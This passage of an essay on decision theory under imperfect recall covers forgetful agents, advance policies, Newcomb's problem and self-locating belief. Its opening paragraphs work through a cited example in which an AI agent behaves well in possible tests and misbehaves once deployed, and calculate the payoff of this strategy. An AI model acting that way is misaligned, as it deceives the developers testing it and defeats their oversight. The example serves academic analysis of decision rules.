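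*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a causal thirder can get stuck. A developer tests an AI agent in simulation before deploying it. The agent cannot distinguish tests from deployment and forgets earlier tests. If it misbehaves in a test, it gets 0 and the developer does not deploy it. Once deployed, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well.

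Suppose the developer runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. The probabilities of zero, one and two scheduled tests are then 0.2, 0.16 and 0.64. An agent that behaves well with probability g at every decision point expects

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g).

The best g is about 0.55, which gives an expected payoff of about 2.43. An agent that always misbehaves expects only 2. It calculates that behaving well just once would lower this to 1.8, because one good action usually leads only to a second test that it will fail, so it keeps misbehaving. An evidential double halver considers changing g at every decision point at once and finds the better plan.

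Even that method can fail when the agent has more than one kind of observation. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues give a game in which the method does not rule out a plan worth 1, although another is worth 5/4, because the agent would have to change its responses to two observations at once to reach the better plan. The 2017 paper adds that a choice may also be evidence about what the agent does in situations that are merely similar, which can also lead an evidential halver away from the best plan.

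But single-point reasoning has practical advantages. Finding the best advance plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large problem efficiently. Tewolde and colleagues tested eight algorithms on 61 problems. A commercial solver designed to guarantee the best plan finished on about 28% of them. Methods that search for plans stable under single-point changes handled much larger problems, and they found the best value in the cases reported in detail where it was known. Tewolde and colleagues also construct a problem where such methods can return a plan arbitrarily worse than the best.

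The approach extends to games with several forgetful players. Such games may have no ordinary equilibrium, but Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that every finite game has at least one single-point equilibrium.

### Choosing a policy in advance

An agent can avoid reconsidering by choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation the agent might make. The agent can evaluate a policy without using self-locating credences, by multiplying the probability of each world by the payoff if every agent in that world follows the policy, and adding up the results.

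The driver's calculation in the bar is of this kind. His only relevant observation is "I am at an exit", so his policy is a single probability, p. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best such plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", despite their doubts about what he should think at the exit. They also mention an older interpretation by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation that gives the same instructions to many agents who cannot communicate. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, also assume that players choose their strategies before the game and are committed to them. Updateless decision theory is a well-known version of this approach in online discussions of decision theory.

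Under this approach, some of the earlier disputes about probability don't affect which action to take. In the earlier example, worlds u and w each have probability 1/2. Only robot 1 sees red in u, while robots 1 and 2 both see red in w. Suppose each robot has a button, and each press loses their owner $3 in u and earns their owner $2 in w. Should a robot press its button when it sees red?

| How the payments combine | Result in u | Result in w | Expected value of "press if red" |
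|---|---|---|---|
| Each press counts | −$3 | $4 | $0.50 |
| Only the first press counts | −$3 | $2 | −$0.50 |

The designer's choice depends on how the payments combine, which is an ordinary fact about the buttons, so the designer does not have to decide whether a robot that reads red should give w a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. Adding a thousand machines that never see red and have no buttons would not change the choice, though it could change a credence based on self-sampling. Shaw, in *De se belief and rational choice*, similarly argues that in special cases such as Sleeping Beauty, rational choice does not depend on credences about one's own position.

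But the method requires payoffs that depend only on the world, and a selfish agent's payoffs may also depend on who he is in it. Suppose Dr. Evil expects his enemies to duplicate him and chooses a policy in advance for whoever receives their threat. If he cares only about what happens to Dr. Evil, he should choose never to surrender, because only the duplicate will suffer. Elga's Dr. Evil has already received the threat and thinks he may be the duplicate, so he has a selfish reason to surrender. Both want to protect themselves, but only the first is sure which person that is. An agent can choose a policy without self-locating credences here only if something else has determined whose welfare counts.

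Other researchers have tried to recover the best policy from self-locating beliefs. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer begin with Newcomb's problem. A predictor put a million dollars in an opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and put a thousand dollars in another box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since your choice cannot change their contents. But the best policy to choose in advance is to take only the opaque box.

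However, you might be a simulation that the predictor is running to make its prediction. In that case, taking only the opaque box would cause the predictor to fill that box for the real you. If you care about what the real you wins and give probability s to being the simulation, taking one box gains an expected $1,000,000s and costs an expected $1,000(1 − s), so it is the better choice whenever s is greater than 1/1,001. X here ranges over the simulated and real choosers, and uncertainty about its value leads a causal decision theorist to the same action as the policy. The argument again depends on whose money the agent cares about, since a simulation that wanted money only for itself would have no reason to take one box.

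### Looking up one's own observation

The policy "brake if you see red" can be written `∀Y (sees(Y, red) → brake(Y))`. This is a zeroth-person statement, so all three robots can agree on it, but a robot that does not know its number cannot work out whether to brake from this statement.

To follow the policy, the robot has to apply it to itself by replacing Y with X, which gives `sees(X, red) → brake(X)`, and then use its own sensor reading. It does not need to know whether X is robot 1, or how likely that is. But however good the policy is, the rule must be connected to the robot's own sensor and wheels.

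A policy depends only on observations, so it can distinguish between agents only if their observations differ. Lopez's sets of experiences are therefore enough to state the policy's conditions, although they could not express "I am robot 1". If robots 1 and 2 both read red in w and have no other sensors, the policy must treat them alike. It can have each brake with probability 1/2, so that sometimes only one does, but it cannot determine which one.
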